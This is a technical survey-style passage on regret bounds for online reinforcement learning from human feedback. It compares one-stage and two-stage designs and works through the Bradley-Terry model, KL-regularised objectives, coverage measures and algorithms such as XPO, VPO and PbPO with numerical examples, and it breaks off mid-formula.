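# Regret bounds for online reinforcement learning from human feedback: one-stage and two-stage designs

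## What the learner does, what regret counts and what a stage is

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's judgements of the models' answers. A person marks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and training makes answers like it more likely. In offline RLHF, the developers collect all the comparisons before training begins. In online RLHF, they keep collecting comparisons as the model changes, so each new batch covers answers from a newer model. Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, report that the developers of Claude and LLaMA 2 repeated this loop roughly every week. For LLaMA 2, this added about 1.4 million comparisons to 1.5 million from open datasets.

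Human comparisons are expensive, so theorists have asked how few an online learner needs. As elsewhere in reinforcement learning, a learner that shows people only the answers it currently rates highest may never find out that another answer was better, while one that experiments widely uses many rounds on poor answers. Regret is the total, over all rounds, of how far the learner's policy fell short of the best one. Some algorithms apply a single rule in every round, and others first learn about rewards and then deploy a policy computed from what they learned. The two designs are hard to compare because papers disagree about what regret includes and use "two-stage" to mean at least three different things.

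### One round

A policy, such as a language model, assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt. Most of the theory treats a whole response as a single choice, which makes the problem a contextual bandit. In each round, a prompt arrives, the learner responds, and it gets feedback only on what it tried. The next prompt does not depend on earlier rounds. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) uses a more general setting in which the learner builds the response token by token, with the bandit as the one-step case.

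Each round t runs as follows:

1. A prompt x arrives from a fixed distribution.
2. The learner draws one response from its current policy pi_t and another from a second policy, which may or may not be the same.
3. A person marks the better response.
4. The learner adds the result to its data and computes pi_(t+1).

The label in step 3 is random. Most of the theorems assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which every response has a hidden reward r(x, a) between 0 and R, and only the difference in rewards affects the choice:

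P(a1 preferred to a2) = sigma(r(x, a1) − r(x, a2)), where sigma(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Suppose a single prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C, with rewards 1, 0.5 and 0. People prefer A to B 62% of the time, B to C 62% of the time, and A to C 73% of the time, so even the best response loses 27% of its comparisons with the worst.

Adding 10 to all three rewards would change none of these percentages, because comparisons identify only differences in reward, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) stress in their statistical survey, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Any method that favours reward estimates with high values therefore needs a baseline to measure those values against. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, describe the usual fix of subtracting the average reward of a fixed "calibration" policy. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards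 Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, point out that the choice of calibration policy doesn't affect regret, because the same amount is subtracted from the best policy's value and the learner's.

The learner usually estimates rewards from the labels by maximum likelihood, choosing the reward function that maximises the sum of log sigma(r(winner) − r(loser)) over all comparisons so far. If A has won 62 of 100 comparisons with B, the fitted reward gap is log(62/38), about 0.49, with a standard error of about 0.21. Liu and colleagues note that when the reward is linear in features of the prompt and response, the fit is a logistic regression on feature differences.

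Large gaps are hard to measure this way. If two rewards differ by 10, the worse response wins about once in 22,000 comparisons, and until it does, the learner cannot distinguish a gap of 10 from a gap of 20 from the data. Many of the theorems include a factor of exp(R) or exp(2R) for this reason. In 2024, Xie and colleagues called this factor intrinsic to the Bradley-Terry model. Li and Yan have since proved a bound without it for a single prompt with finitely many responses, so the factor also depends on the algorithm and the proof.

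### The objective and its optimum

The learner does not simply maximise reward. Xiong and colleagues give the example of a reward for safety, whose maximiser tends to avoid answering at all. A fitted reward is also unreliable for responses unlike those in the data. The standard objective therefore charges the policy for moving away from the reference policy pi_ref, which is the model before preference training:

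J(pi) = (average reward under pi) − beta × KL(pi ‖ pi_ref).

The KL divergence is the average, over responses drawn from pi, of log(pi/pi_ref). It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they become more different. The weight beta sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence. Xiong and colleagues write eta for beta, but Wang, Hong and Wang (2026), in *When Greedy Sampling Explores*, write eta for 1/beta.

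The policy that maximises J has a closed form. It takes pi_ref and reweights each response by the exponential of its reward:

pi*(a | x) = pi_ref(a | x) × exp(r(x, a)/beta) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to one. Its value is the average over prompts of beta × log Z(x). The same formula gives the learner a policy for any estimated reward, with the estimate in place of r.

In the example, let pi_ref be uniform and beta be 0.5. The weights for A, B and C are e², e and 1, which gives pi* probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). Its average reward is 0.788 and its penalty for distance from pi_ref is 0.133, so J(pi*) is about 0.654. The reference policy has an average reward of 0.5 and no penalty, so J(pi_ref) = 0.5. A policy that always answers A has the full reward of 1 but a penalty of 0.549, so its J is 0.451, which is worse than leaving pi_ref unchanged.

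A beta of 0.5 is mild for rewards on this scale. Li and Yan cite best values of 0.01 to 0.02 for InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model. At beta = 0.02, the optimal policy in the example would give an answer other than A about once in 70 billion times. The quantity exp(R/beta), which bounds how far pi* can raise a response's probability above its probability under pi_ref, rises from 7.4 at beta = 0.5 to about 5 × 10^21 at beta = 0.02. Many regret bounds contain this quantity or a similar one, so the same theorem can give an informative bound at one beta and a useless one at another, even though its dependence on T looks excellent at both.

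### What regret counts

After T rounds the regret is

Regret(T) = the sum over t = 1, ..., T of J(pi*) − J(pi_t).

A learner that never updates and keeps drawing from pi_ref loses 0.154 per round in the example, or about 154 after a thousand rounds. A useful learner's regret grows more slowly than T, so its average loss per round goes to zero. The theorems mostly give regret bounds that grow like the square root of T or a power of log T, multiplied by constants that measure how hard the problem is.

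With the KL term, small errors in the learner's reward estimates cause little regret. A lemma of Xiong and colleagues implies that J(pi*) − J(pi) equals beta × KL(pi ‖ pi*). Suppose the learner estimates the rewards of B and C correctly but puts A's at 0.5, the same as B's. Its policy is then about (0.42, 0.42, 0.16), and it loses 0.062 per round. If it puts A's reward at 0.75, which halves the error, it loses 0.015 per round, about a quarter as much. Without the KL term, a reward maximiser that ranks B even slightly above A answers B every time and loses 0.5 per round.

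A regret bound also gives a bound on sample complexity, the number of comparisons needed to find one good policy. Chen and colleagues show this by picking one of the T policies uniformly at random. Its expected shortfall is the expected regret divided by T, and by Markov's inequality the actual shortfall exceeds 1/delta times that average with probability at most delta. So if expected regret is at most C × √T, the chosen policy is within C/(delta × √T) of the optimum with probability at least 1 − delta. Xie and colleagues instead return the best of the policies, which they propose to identify with validation data. The best policy is at least as good as the average, so this removes the factor 1/delta but requires extra data.

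The number of rounds this conversion gives depends heavily on the regret rate. With all constants set to 1, reaching an average shortfall of 0.01 takes 10,000 rounds if regret is √T and about 650 if it is log T. Good sample complexity, however, does not imply low regret, and this is the basic problem with exploring first and committing afterwards. A learner might draw from pi_ref for 10,000 rounds and then fit an excellent policy. Its sample complexity would be good, but in the example it would have accumulated regret of more than 1,500 along the way.

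### Which response is charged

Each round produces two responses, but the regret formula includes only one policy. The algorithms differ in where the second response comes from and whether it counts towards regret. The table includes exploratory preference optimisation (XPO), from Xie and colleagues, and value-incentivised preference optimisation (VPO), from Cen and colleagues. Chen and colleagues present VPO with its regret theorem.

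| Algorithm | First response | Second response | Regret counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XPO, Xie and colleagues | pi_t | pi_ref | pi_t |
| Main policy and "enhancer", Xiong and colleagues | main policy | enhancer, or pi_ref if earlier data are diverse enough | main policy; in a second version, the average of the two |
| VPO, as in Chen and colleagues | pi_t | pi_t | pi_t |
| Adaptive calibration, Li and Yan | pi_(t−1) | pi_t | pi_t |

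Whether regret counts one response or both hardly matters for VPO, since both come from the same policy. In Li and Yan's design, the second policy is the first policy from the previous round, so counting both would roughly double the total without changing the rate. The choice matters for XPO because the response from pi_ref falls short by 0.154 in every round of the example, however much the learner has learned, and the regret bound omits this shortfall.

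Xiong and colleagues explain that leaving the second policy out of the regret frees the designer to choose it purely for the information it brings. They also define an average regret, which counts half of each policy's shortfall. Under that definition, a learner that always draws its second response from pi_ref incurs regret of at least 0.077 per round in the example, so its total regret grows in proportion to T even if pi_t is perfect from the start. To keep average regret low, Xiong and colleagues restrict the enhancer to policies whose KL distance from the main policy, weighted by beta, does not exceed the uncertainty they would help to resolve. As that uncertainty shrinks, the enhancer must move closer to the main policy.

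The right definition of regret depends on who reads the responses. If users of a deployed model see both answers side by side, both affect them, so the average regret of the two is the fair measure. If paid annotators compare the answers while users see only those from pi_t, it makes sense to count the regret of pi_t alone. If nobody uses the model until training is over, regret measures a loss that no user experiences, and sample complexity is a better measure. Most of the headline rates bound the regret of one policy, as do Wang and colleagues' results on comparisons.

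### Regret on J and regret on reward

Some results concern regret on reward alone, with no KL term. In the example, at beta = 0.5, a learner cannot do well on both this regret and regret on J. The policy pi* has zero regret on J by definition but earns 0.212 less reward per round than "always A", which has zero regret on reward but loses 0.204 per round on J.

When beta is small, regret in J is close to regret in reward. Because J(pi*) is at least J(q) for any policy q, the learner's shortfall in reward against q is at most its shortfall in J plus beta × KL(q ‖ pi_ref). For q = "always A", the KL divergence is log 3, about 1.10, so the added term is 0.55 at beta = 0.5 and only 0.011 at beta = 0.01. Xie and colleagues use this to turn guarantees on J into guarantees on reward, by letting beta shrink as a power of 1/T. They note that this works only if the bound does not contain exp(1/beta),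 which would grow faster than the rest of the bound could shrink. Bounds that rely on a large beta therefore concern a different quantity from bounds on reward, and comparing their rates in T can mislead.

Other papers do not assume a hidden reward. People may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and no assignment of rewards reproduces such a cycle. Wang and colleagues prove results for a general preference model that allows cycles, as well as for Bradley-Terry. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studies a version in which preferences depend on features of the responses. In this setting, the objective is a game between the learner's policy and an opponent's. The learner's score is its win rate, adjusted by a penalty on each player for departing from pi_ref. By symmetry, the learner scores exactly one half when both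 play the equilibrium policy. Regret in a round is one half minus the learner's score against the opponent policy that lowers this score the most. Because this regret is measured against a worst-case opponent, its size is not comparable with that of regret on J, even when the rates in T look similar.

### Three meanings of "two-stage"

In the survey by Liu and colleagues, "two-stage RLHF" means fitting a reward model and then optimising the policy against it. The "one-stage" alternative is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy directly to the comparisons. Xiong and colleagues also speak of two stages in this sense. The distinction concerns how the learner makes a single update, in step 4 of the round, and is unrelated to how it spreads its exploration over time.

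In bandit theory, "two-stage" more often describes a method that explores and then commits. The learner gathers comparisons by a fixed scheme, stops, computes a policy and keeps it. A one-stage method applies the same rule in every round to all the data collected so far. In greedy sampling, the simplest example, the learner fits the rewards or preferences, computes the policy that would be optimal if the fit were exact, and samples responses from it. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025) proves that its regret grows only like log T. Lee and colleagues prove bounds for both greedy sampling and explore-then-commit on the same problem, one of the few direct comparisons of the two schedules.

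The remaining sense of "stage" concerns where the deployed policy comes from. In *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) let an online learner borrow policies that its own update rule did not produce. Some are optimal for an existing but imperfect reward function, such as one trained for another language or one that scores a summary by its overlap with an expert's. Another comes from running an offline method on the data the learner has accumulated, which they call self-transfer. Gathering knowledge and turning it into a policy are separate activities here too, but they can alternate throughout training, with no single point at which the learner commits to a policy.

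An algorithm can have two stages under one of these definitions and one under another. VPO has two stages in the survey's sense because it fits a reward and then optimises a policy, but its schedule has one stage because it repeats both steps in every round. Chen and colleagues use the closed form for pi* to rewrite VPO's two steps as a single loss over policies with the same solution, so even the survey's classification can depend on how the algorithm is written. A learner that explores first and then fits its final policy by DPO would be one-stage in the survey's sense, but a bandit theorist would call it two-stage.

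Regret depends on the schedule and the source of the deployed policy, because these determine which responses people see and when. Here, a two-stage design has a first stage that gathers information about rewards and a second that deploys a policy computed from that information. Whether the learner keeps a separate reward model also matters, but mainly for how well each update uses its data.

### How theorists measure the difficulty

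The strength of a bound such as C × √T depends on C, which the theorems express in terms of a few measures.

The coverage coefficient measures how useful one policy's data would be for learning about another policy. Huang and colleagues define the coverage of a target policy by a data-gathering policy as the average, over responses drawn from the target, of the target's probability divided by the data-gathering policy's. The coefficient is 1 if the two policies are identical. In the example, the coverage coefficient of pi* by pi_ref is about 1.53, so data from pi_ref would be nearly as useful as data from pi* itself. If the data-gathering policy instead answered A once in a hundred times and split the rest evenly between B and C, the coefficient would rise to about 44, because pi* mostly answers A and the data would rarely contain it. The coefficient would be infinite if the data-gathering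 policy never answered A.

Coverability applies the same idea to a whole class of policies and uses the best possible gatherer. It is the smallest number c for which one distribution of responses gives every response at least 1/c of the probability that any policy in the class gives it. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) calls it best-case coverage, while Huang and colleagues call it a worst-case measure. Both descriptions are right, because coverability is defined by the best gatherer and the worst policy and response for that gatherer.

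For a single prompt, coverability is the sum, over all responses, of the highest probability that any policy in the class gives each response. For a class containing only pi_ref and pi*, that is 0.67 + 0.33 + 0.33, or 1.33. For the class of all policies on three responses, it is 3. Suppose instead that there are two responses and pi_ref gives the better one a chance of 1 in 10,000. The coverability of any class of policies on them is at most 2, yet the probability ratio to pi_ref can reach 10,000. Xie and colleagues identify this as the situation where deliberate exploration should help, because good data exist but pi_ref rarely produces them. For real language models, the general upper bound on coverability, the number of possible responses, is too large to be useful. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and answers of 100 tokens, it is about 10^470. A useful bound therefore depends on how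 restricted or how similar the policies in the class are.

The covering number counts how many hypotheses the learner has to tell apart. For a finite class of reward functions, it is the size of the class, and for an infinite class, it is the number of functions needed to have one within a given tolerance of every member. If each of the three rewards can be anything between 0 and 1 and the tolerance is 0.01, 50 values per response are enough, and the covering number is 50³, or 125,000. Regret bounds contain its logarithm, here about 11.7, so a very large class need not make them large. Wang and colleagues state their theorems for finite classes and use covering numbers to extend them to infinite ones. Huang and colleagues state their bounds in notation that hides logarithmic factors, including this one.

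The eluder dimension measures how often a class can surprise a learner that has fitted everything so far. Consider two reward functions that nearly agree on all past responses. If they can still disagree about a new response, the past data do not settle its reward. Wang and colleagues define the uncertainty of a response a as the largest value, over all pairs of functions R1 and R2 in the class, of

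|R1(a) − R2(a)| / √(lambda + the sum over past responses a_i of (R1(a_i) − R2(a_i))²),

where lambda is a small positive constant. The eluder dimension is the largest total that the squared uncertainties can reach over T rounds, with each round counting for at most 1. For comparisons under Bradley-Terry, differences in reward between the two responses replace the rewards.

Suppose the three responses in the example can have any rewards and the learner observes rewards directly. Each response is fully uncertain at first, and after n trials its squared uncertainty is 1/(lambda + n). With lambda = 1 and 100 trials of each response, the squared uncertainties over all trials add up to about 15.6, and the sum grows like 3 × log T. If the learner observes comparisons instead, it has only two reward gaps to learn, because the gaps between A and B and between B and C determine the gap between A and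 C. For rewards linear in d features, a lemma that Xiong and colleagues use shows that the number of surprises above any fixed size is at most roughly proportional to d, however long the learner runs.

The measures can differ greatly on the same problem. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 responses has reward 1, the rest have reward 0, and pi_ref is uniform. There are 1,000 hypotheses, so the logarithm of the covering number is only 6.9. The eluder dimension is at least 999, because a failed try gives almost no information about the untried responses.

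Coverability depends on beta. At beta = 0.5, the KL term limits the optimal policy for each hypothesis to giving that hypothesis's highest-reward answer a probability of 0.7%, and the coverability of the set of these policies is 7.3. At beta = 0.02, each optimal policy gives its highest-reward answer almost every time, and coverability returns to 1,000. A strong KL term makes the search easy by limiting how much there is to gain from it. Wang and colleagues use this in their bound for directly observed rewards, which replaces the eluder dimension with a factor of exp(2/beta). That factor is about 55 at beta = 0.5 and about 10^43 at beta = 0.02.

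## Estimating the reward with a margin of error and then choosing responses

A direct way to run online RLHF is to refit the reward function after every round, estimate how far off the fit could be, and use both to choose the next two responses. The idea comes from dueling bandits, in which a learner repeatedly picks two options and sees only a noisy report of which won. *Dueling RL* (Pacchiano, Saha and Lee, 2023) extended it to trajectories, which are whole sequences of states and actions.

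Their learner runs two policies in each round and receives a judge's preference between the two resulting trajectories. A trajectory's score is linear in d known features of the whole sequence, so it need not be a sum of rewards for single steps. The learner keeps every policy that no other policy beats by more than the margin of error, then runs the pair whose comparison is most uncertain. Regret counts both policies and has no KL term. If the dynamics (how actions change the state) are known, regret grows like kappa × d × √T, up to logarithms, where kappa measures how flat the sigmoid can get. Unknown dynamics add terms that grow with the number of states and actions. These terms don't arise for a language model, because its next state is the text so far plus the new token.

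### The confidence ellipsoid

Xiong and colleagues brought this approach to the KL-regularised objective. They assume a linear reward, r(x, a) = theta* · phi(x, a), where phi(x, a) is a list of d known features and theta* is an unknown list of d weights. A comparison of a1 with a2 carries information only about the direction z = phi(x, a1) − phi(x, a2). The learner records the directions it has tried in a matrix,

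V_t = lambda × I + the sum over past comparisons of z_i z_iᵀ,

and measures its uncertainty about a new direction by

u_t(z) = √(zᵀ V_t⁻¹ z).

This is small when many past comparisons have pointed along z. In the example with responses A, B and C, suppose each response has its own feature, so theta* is the vector of their rewards, (1, 0.5, 0). With lambda = 1 and no data, u is 1.41 for every pair. After 100 comparisons of A with B, u falls to 0.10 for that pair but only to 1.23 for A and C.

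The maximum-likelihood estimate theta_t comes with a guarantee. With high probability, in every round,

√((theta_t − theta*)ᵀ V_t (theta_t − theta*)) ≤ rho, where rho is roughly kappa × √(d log T).

The weights that satisfy this inequality form an ellipsoid around theta_t that is narrower in directions the learner has tested more often. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality then bounds the error in any predicted reward gap by rho × u_t(z).

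### Where the exponential factor comes from

Kappa enters the analysis through the curvature of the likelihood, which determines how precisely theta can be estimated from the data. A comparison between responses whose true gap is g adds curvature in proportion to the sigmoid's slope at g, 1/(2 + exp(g) + exp(−g)). The slope is 0.25 at a gap of 0, 0.235 at 0.5 and 0.000045 at 10. Measuring a gap of 10 as precisely as a gap of 0.5 therefore takes about 5,000 times as many comparisons.

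Xiong and colleagues treat every comparison as if it were as uninformative as the worst one. They replace each slope by the smallest possible value, 1/kappa, where

kappa = 2 + exp(R) + exp(−R)

if reward gaps can reach R. Kappa is about 5 at R = 1 and 22,000 at R = 10. The radius rho is proportional to kappa, and so is the regret bound.

### From the ellipsoid to √T regret

In each round, the main policy pi_t is the optimal policy for the estimated rewards. To find its shortfall, add and subtract the value of both policies under those estimates. Because pi_t is optimal for them, the terms combine into

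J(pi*) − J(pi_t) = (theta_t − theta*) · (phi(pi_t) − phi(pi*)) − beta × KL(pi* ‖ pi_t),

where phi(pi) is the average feature list of responses from pi. When the learner put A's reward at 0.5 in the earlier example, the first term was 0.1215 and the second 0.0598, which gives the loss of 0.062 per round.

The first term is a reward error in the direction phi(pi_t) − phi(pi*), so it is at most rho times the uncertainty in that direction. This bound is not yet useful because the learner does not know pi* and may never sample responses from it, so the uncertainty may not fall.

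The enhancer, the second policy in each round, solves this problem. It is the candidate whose comparison with pi_t is most uncertain. A policy pi is a candidate if beta × KL(pi ‖ pi_t) is at most rho times the uncertainty between pi and pi_t. The optimal policy pi* always meets this condition, because its value is at least that of pi_t and so the right-hand side of the identity above cannot be negative. The uncertainty between the enhancer and pi_t is therefore at least as large as that between pi* and pi_t, and the shortfall in round t is at most rho × u_t, where u_t now stands for the uncertainty between the two policies the learner compares.

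It remains to show that u_t cannot stay large, which is the job of the elliptical potential argument. Adding a comparison z to the data multiplies the determinant of V_t by exactly 1 + u_t(z)². The determinant starts at lambda^d and, if each z has length at most 1, cannot exceed (lambda + T/d)^d after T comparisons. Taking logarithms gives

the sum of log(1 + u_t²) ≤ d × log(1 + T/(lambda × d)).

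When u² is at most 1, it is also at most 2 × log(1 + u²). So the squared uncertainties, each capped at 1, add up to at most 2d × log(1 + T/(lambda × d)). Each uncertain comparison adds to this sum, whose bound grows only logarithmically with T. The learner samples individual responses, while u_t concerns the policies' averages. Xiong and colleagues account for this difference with a concentration inequality that triples the bound.

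A second use of Cauchy-Schwarz, this time across rounds, turns squares into a plain sum: T numbers add up to at most the square root of T times the sum of their squares. Hence

Regret(T) ≤ rho × √(6 × T × d × log(1 + T/(lambda × d))),

which is about kappa × d × √T once the value of rho goes in. To see the scale, take d = 10 and lambda = 1 and leave out the tripling. Over 10,000 rounds the uncertainties add up to at most about 1,180, and over a million rounds to about 15,200, so a hundredfold increase in rounds raises the total only thirteenfold.

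The enhancer's value can fall below that of pi_t by at most 2 × rho × u_t. Reward error contributes at most rho × u_t, and the candidate rule limits the KL term to the same amount. The average regret of the two policies therefore also grows like √T.

### What the bound leaves out

As the estimates improve, pi_t moves towards pi*, so the reward error and the difference between the policies shrink together, which is why halving the error in the example cut the loss to about a quarter. The derivation loses some of this benefit of the KL term when it replaces pi* with the enhancer, because the bound then no longer reflects the shrinking difference between pi_t and pi*. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* has since improved the rate to log T, but its bound includes a factor exponential in 1/beta.

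Kappa has a larger effect on sample complexity, where it is squared. Xiong and colleagues' method needs about kappa² × d²/epsilon² comparisons to come within epsilon of the optimum, and kappa² is roughly 5 × 10^8 at R = 10. *Avoiding exp(R) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration* later replaced the exponential dependence on R with a polynomial one.

The same analysis requires relatively few model updates. If the learner collects comparisons in batches, the number of batches T only has to exceed d × log T, which means about 36 batches when d = 10. Greater accuracy requires larger batches rather than more of them, which suits developers who retrain weekly.

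The enhancer is harder to implement in practice because a neural network's uncertainty has no closed form. Xiong and colleagues point to substitutes already in use. Claude's developers compared answers from checkpoints saved at different stages of training, and LLaMA 2's developers also varied the sampling temperature. Another option is to draw n answers from the main policy and keep the one with the highest estimated reward. This keeps the KL distance below log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.2 for n = 8, but the resulting comparison may not be the most uncertain one, so the theorem does not cover it. XPO and VPO avoid calculating uncertainty by building exploration into the policy's training objective.

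Although each update has two stages, reward fitting and policy optimisation, the schedule has only one stage because the same rule chooses both policies in every round.

### One pass over the data

Refitting the reward model by maximum likelihood gets slower as comparisons accumulate. In round t, every gradient step runs over all t comparisons and an accurate fit takes about log t steps, so the time per round grows like t × log t. The learner also has to store every comparison. *Provably Efficient Online RLHF with One-Pass Reward Modeling* (Li, Qian and colleagues, 2025) instead uses each comparison once and then discards it.

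The learner keeps only its current estimate and a matrix H_t. When a label arrives, it computes the gradient of the loss on that one comparison, which is (predicted probability − label) × z. It multiplies the gradient by the inverse of H_t, adjusted for the new comparison, and takes one step of fixed size. If the new weights are too large, it projects them back into the allowed range. Finally, it adds z zᵀ, weighted by the sigmoid's slope at the new estimate, to H_t. Time and memory per round depend on d but not on t.

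The weighting also tightens the confidence bound. V_t counts all comparisons equally, so the analysis must assume the worst slope for each one. H_t weights each comparison by its estimated slope, and the confidence radius measured with H_t doesn't contain kappa. Li and colleagues then convert the result back to V_t, which introduces a factor of √kappa instead of kappa. At R = 10, that is about 150 instead of 22,000.

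The estimator is applied to a deployed model whose users see both responses. The first response has the highest estimated reward. The second maximises its estimated reward plus the margin of error on its difference from the first, which favours responses that are both promising and informative. Regret averages the two responses' shortfalls in reward, with no KL term, and grows like d × √(kappa × T). This improves on the bound of Pacchiano and colleagues by a factor of √kappa.

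This deployment method uses a one-stage schedule, but the estimator works equally well with two stages. In another algorithm from the same paper, the learner spends T rounds asking about the most uncertain prompt and pair of responses it can find. It then averages its reward estimates and commits to the policy that maximises the average. The final policy's shortfall is about d × √(kappa/T), but there is no bound on what the learner loses while collecting data.

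Experiments show the saving in time. With 6,400 actively selected comparisons, training a reward model on top of Llama-3-8B-Instruct took 1,489 seconds, against 4,982 for maximum likelihood, and accuracy was 70.4% against 69.8%. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the times were 1,325 and 4,701 seconds, and accuracy was 67.1% against 67.3%. Given spreads of 0.3 to 0.5 points, these runs are better evidence of equal accuracy in under a third of the time than of higher accuracy. They also approximate H_t and the uncertainty, so they do not test the regret theorem itself.

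### Playing the policy against the reward model

The methods so far choose their main response by trusting the best estimate. Jia (2026), in *Bootstrapping LLMs via Preference-Based Policy Optimization*, has the learner trust only what every plausible reward function supports. The algorithm, PbPO, repeats two steps in every round:

1. It picks an enhancer that maximises uncertainty relative to the previous round's policy, and collects one comparison between the two.
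2. It forms a confidence set of all reward functions whose log-likelihood is close to the maximum, and picks the policy with the largest worst-case lead over the previous policy across that set.

Suppose the previous policy always answers B, and the data allow A's lead over B to be anything from −0.1 to 0.9. An optimistic learner would try A, but PbPO stays with B because A could be worse, and it switches to A only when the whole range is above zero. PbPO can always keep the old policy, whose lead over itself is zero, so no update makes the policy worse as long as the true reward is in the set.

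The enhancer keeps this cautious rule from getting stuck. The new policy's shortfall is at most the confidence set's width in the direction between pi* and the previous policy. The enhancer picks the widest direction from the previous policy, so the elliptical potential argument applies again and gives regret of about kappa × d × √T. Jia also proves a lower bound of d × √T, so the main gap between the two bounds is the factor kappa.

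This regret counts only reward, and only for the main policy. Jia's enhancer, unlike that of Xiong and colleagues, has no KL limit and ignores estimated reward. In the three-response example, it would keep comparing A with B and C long after the learner had settled on A, because those pairs would remain the most uncertain. A regret that counted both responses would then grow in proportion to T.

Jia's two steps alternate in every round, so the schedule has one stage. The learner solves one game for both the policy and the least favourable reward function, so it does not fit a single reward model before optimising.

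GPT-4 supplied the preference labels in the experiments. After 300 rounds of 32 comparisons each, PbPO with a reward for whole responses raised LLaMA2-7B's average accuracy on five reasoning and knowledge benchmarks to 57.1%, compared with 50.8% for online DPO and 49.9% for an online method modelled on that of Xiong and colleagues. Removing the enhancer lowered the final scores, but replacing the worst-case game with ordinary reward fitting lowered them more. The regret proof relies on the enhancer for exploration, so the game's larger benefit may come from protecting against errors in the reward model. The theory does not capture this benefit because it assumes a correctly specified linear reward.

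## Optimistic exploration inside a single policy objective

Several algorithms from 2024 and 2025, including XPO and VPO, explore by adding one term to the direct preference optimisation (DPO) loss, so they don't need a confidence ellipsoid.

### Writing the reward in terms of the policy

*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) uses the closed form for the optimal policy in reverse. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

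r(x, a) = beta × log(pi(a | x)/pi_ref(a | x)) + beta × log Z(x).

The first term on the right is the policy's implicit reward. In the three-response example at beta = 0.5, pi* has probabilities of about (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) and pi_ref is uniform, so the implicit rewards of A, B and C are 0.35, −0.15 and −0.65. Each is the true reward (1, 0.5 or 0) minus beta × log Z, which is 0.65 here.

For a language model, Z is a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. But the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so Z cancels. Substituting the implicit reward into the likelihood gives the DPO loss,

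L_DPO(pi) = −sum over comparisons of log sigma(beta × log(pi(w)/pi_ref(w)) − beta × log(pi(l)/pi_ref(l))),

where w is the winner and l the loser. Minimising it over policies does the work of both fitting a reward function and finding its optimal policy. The learner needs only the probabilities that the two models give to responses already in the data.

### How online DPO can miss a good response

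Online DPO minimises this loss over all comparisons so far, draws two responses from the resulting policy, gets a label and repeats. Xie and colleagues prove that the number of rounds online DPO needs can grow exponentially in 1/beta. Their example has one prompt and two responses, with rewards 1 and 0.5. The reference policy gives the better response with probability exp(−1/(8 × beta)), and the policy class contains only pi_ref and pi*.

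Until the better response is sampled, both responses in every comparison are the worse one. Their implicit rewards are then equal under any policy, so each comparison adds log 2 to every policy's loss. The proof assumes that the learner breaks this tie in favour of pi_ref. Gradient descent starting from pi_ref would do the same, because the loss is flat. With a probability of about 37%, the learner is still at pi_ref after 134,000 rounds at beta = 0.01, and after 36 billion at beta = 0.005. Its regret is at least 1/8 in each of those rounds.

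Online DPO fails because it samples only from its current policy, which inherits pi_ref's low probability of giving the better response. Always giving that response would gain almost 0.5 in reward and incur a KL penalty of only 0.125, so the penalty does not justify the failure. The problem is also not inherently hard, since its coverability is at most 2.

### Fitting rewards with a bias towards high value

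Cen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization*, add optimism when the learner fits the reward. For any reward function r, let J*(r) be the best value a policy could reach if r were the true reward. Each round of their algorithm, VPO, has two steps:

1. Fit the reward function that minimises the negative log-likelihood of the comparisons minus alpha × J*(r).
2. Compute the optimal policy for that reward function.

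Among reward functions that fit the data about equally well, step 1 favours one that predicts a high value. The learner then acts on that prediction and either obtains the predicted value or collects data that can correct the estimate. VPO uses a fixed calibration policy, pi_cal, as its baseline and allows only reward functions that average zero under it.

The two steps collapse into one because r − beta × log(pi_r/pi_ref) equals beta × log Z for every response, where pi_r is the optimal policy for r. J*(r) is the average of beta × log Z over prompts, so averaging the left-hand side over any policy's responses gives J*(r). Under pi_cal the reward averages zero, which leaves

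J*(r) = −beta × (average over pi_cal's responses of log(pi_r/pi_ref)).

In the three-response example with pi_cal = pi_ref, the implicit rewards average −0.154, so J* is 0.154. This is exactly how far J(pi*) exceeds J(pi_ref). Substituting the formula into step 1 and dropping a constant gives a loss over policies alone:

L_VPO(pi) = L_DPO(pi) + alpha × beta × (average over pi_cal's responses of log pi).

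The new term lowers the probability of pi_cal's usual responses, which shifts probability to other responses. The DPO part counteracts this shift where the comparisons contradict it. Reversing the sign of the new term gives a pessimistic version for offline data.

### Testing the optimistic estimate against pi_ref

XPO, the algorithm of Xie and colleagues, has almost the same loss:

L_XPO(pi) = L_DPO(pi) + alpha × (sum over past rounds of log pi(b_i)),

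where b_i is the response that pi_ref gave in round i. This is VPO's term with pi_cal = pi_ref, estimated from responses that the learner has already drawn. Adding it to an online DPO program takes one line of code.

The algorithms differ more in which responses they compare. VPO draws both responses from pi_t, while XPO draws one from pi_t and one from pi_ref. In the two-response problem at beta = 0.01, the worse response has a log-probability of almost 0 under pi_ref and about −37.5 under pi*. After one uninformative comparison, the DPO losses are still tied, so the extra term selects pi*. In the next round, XPO compares the better response with the worse one, a comparison online DPO might not make for 134,000 rounds.

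The regret theorem makes two assumptions. The first, realisability, is that the policy class Pi contains pi*. For a language model, this means some setting of its weights produces pi*. The second bounds probability ratios by requiring that, for some M, every policy in the class satisfies |log(pi/pi_ref)| ≤ M/beta on every response. If each policy in the class is optimal for some reward function with range R, then M is at most R.

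Xie and colleagues state their theorem for the best policy found, but their proof bounds the average shortfall over rounds. Multiplying by T gives, up to a constant and with probability at least 1 − delta,

Regret(T) ≤ (R + M) × exp(2R) × log T × √(C_cov × T × log(|Pi| × T/delta)),

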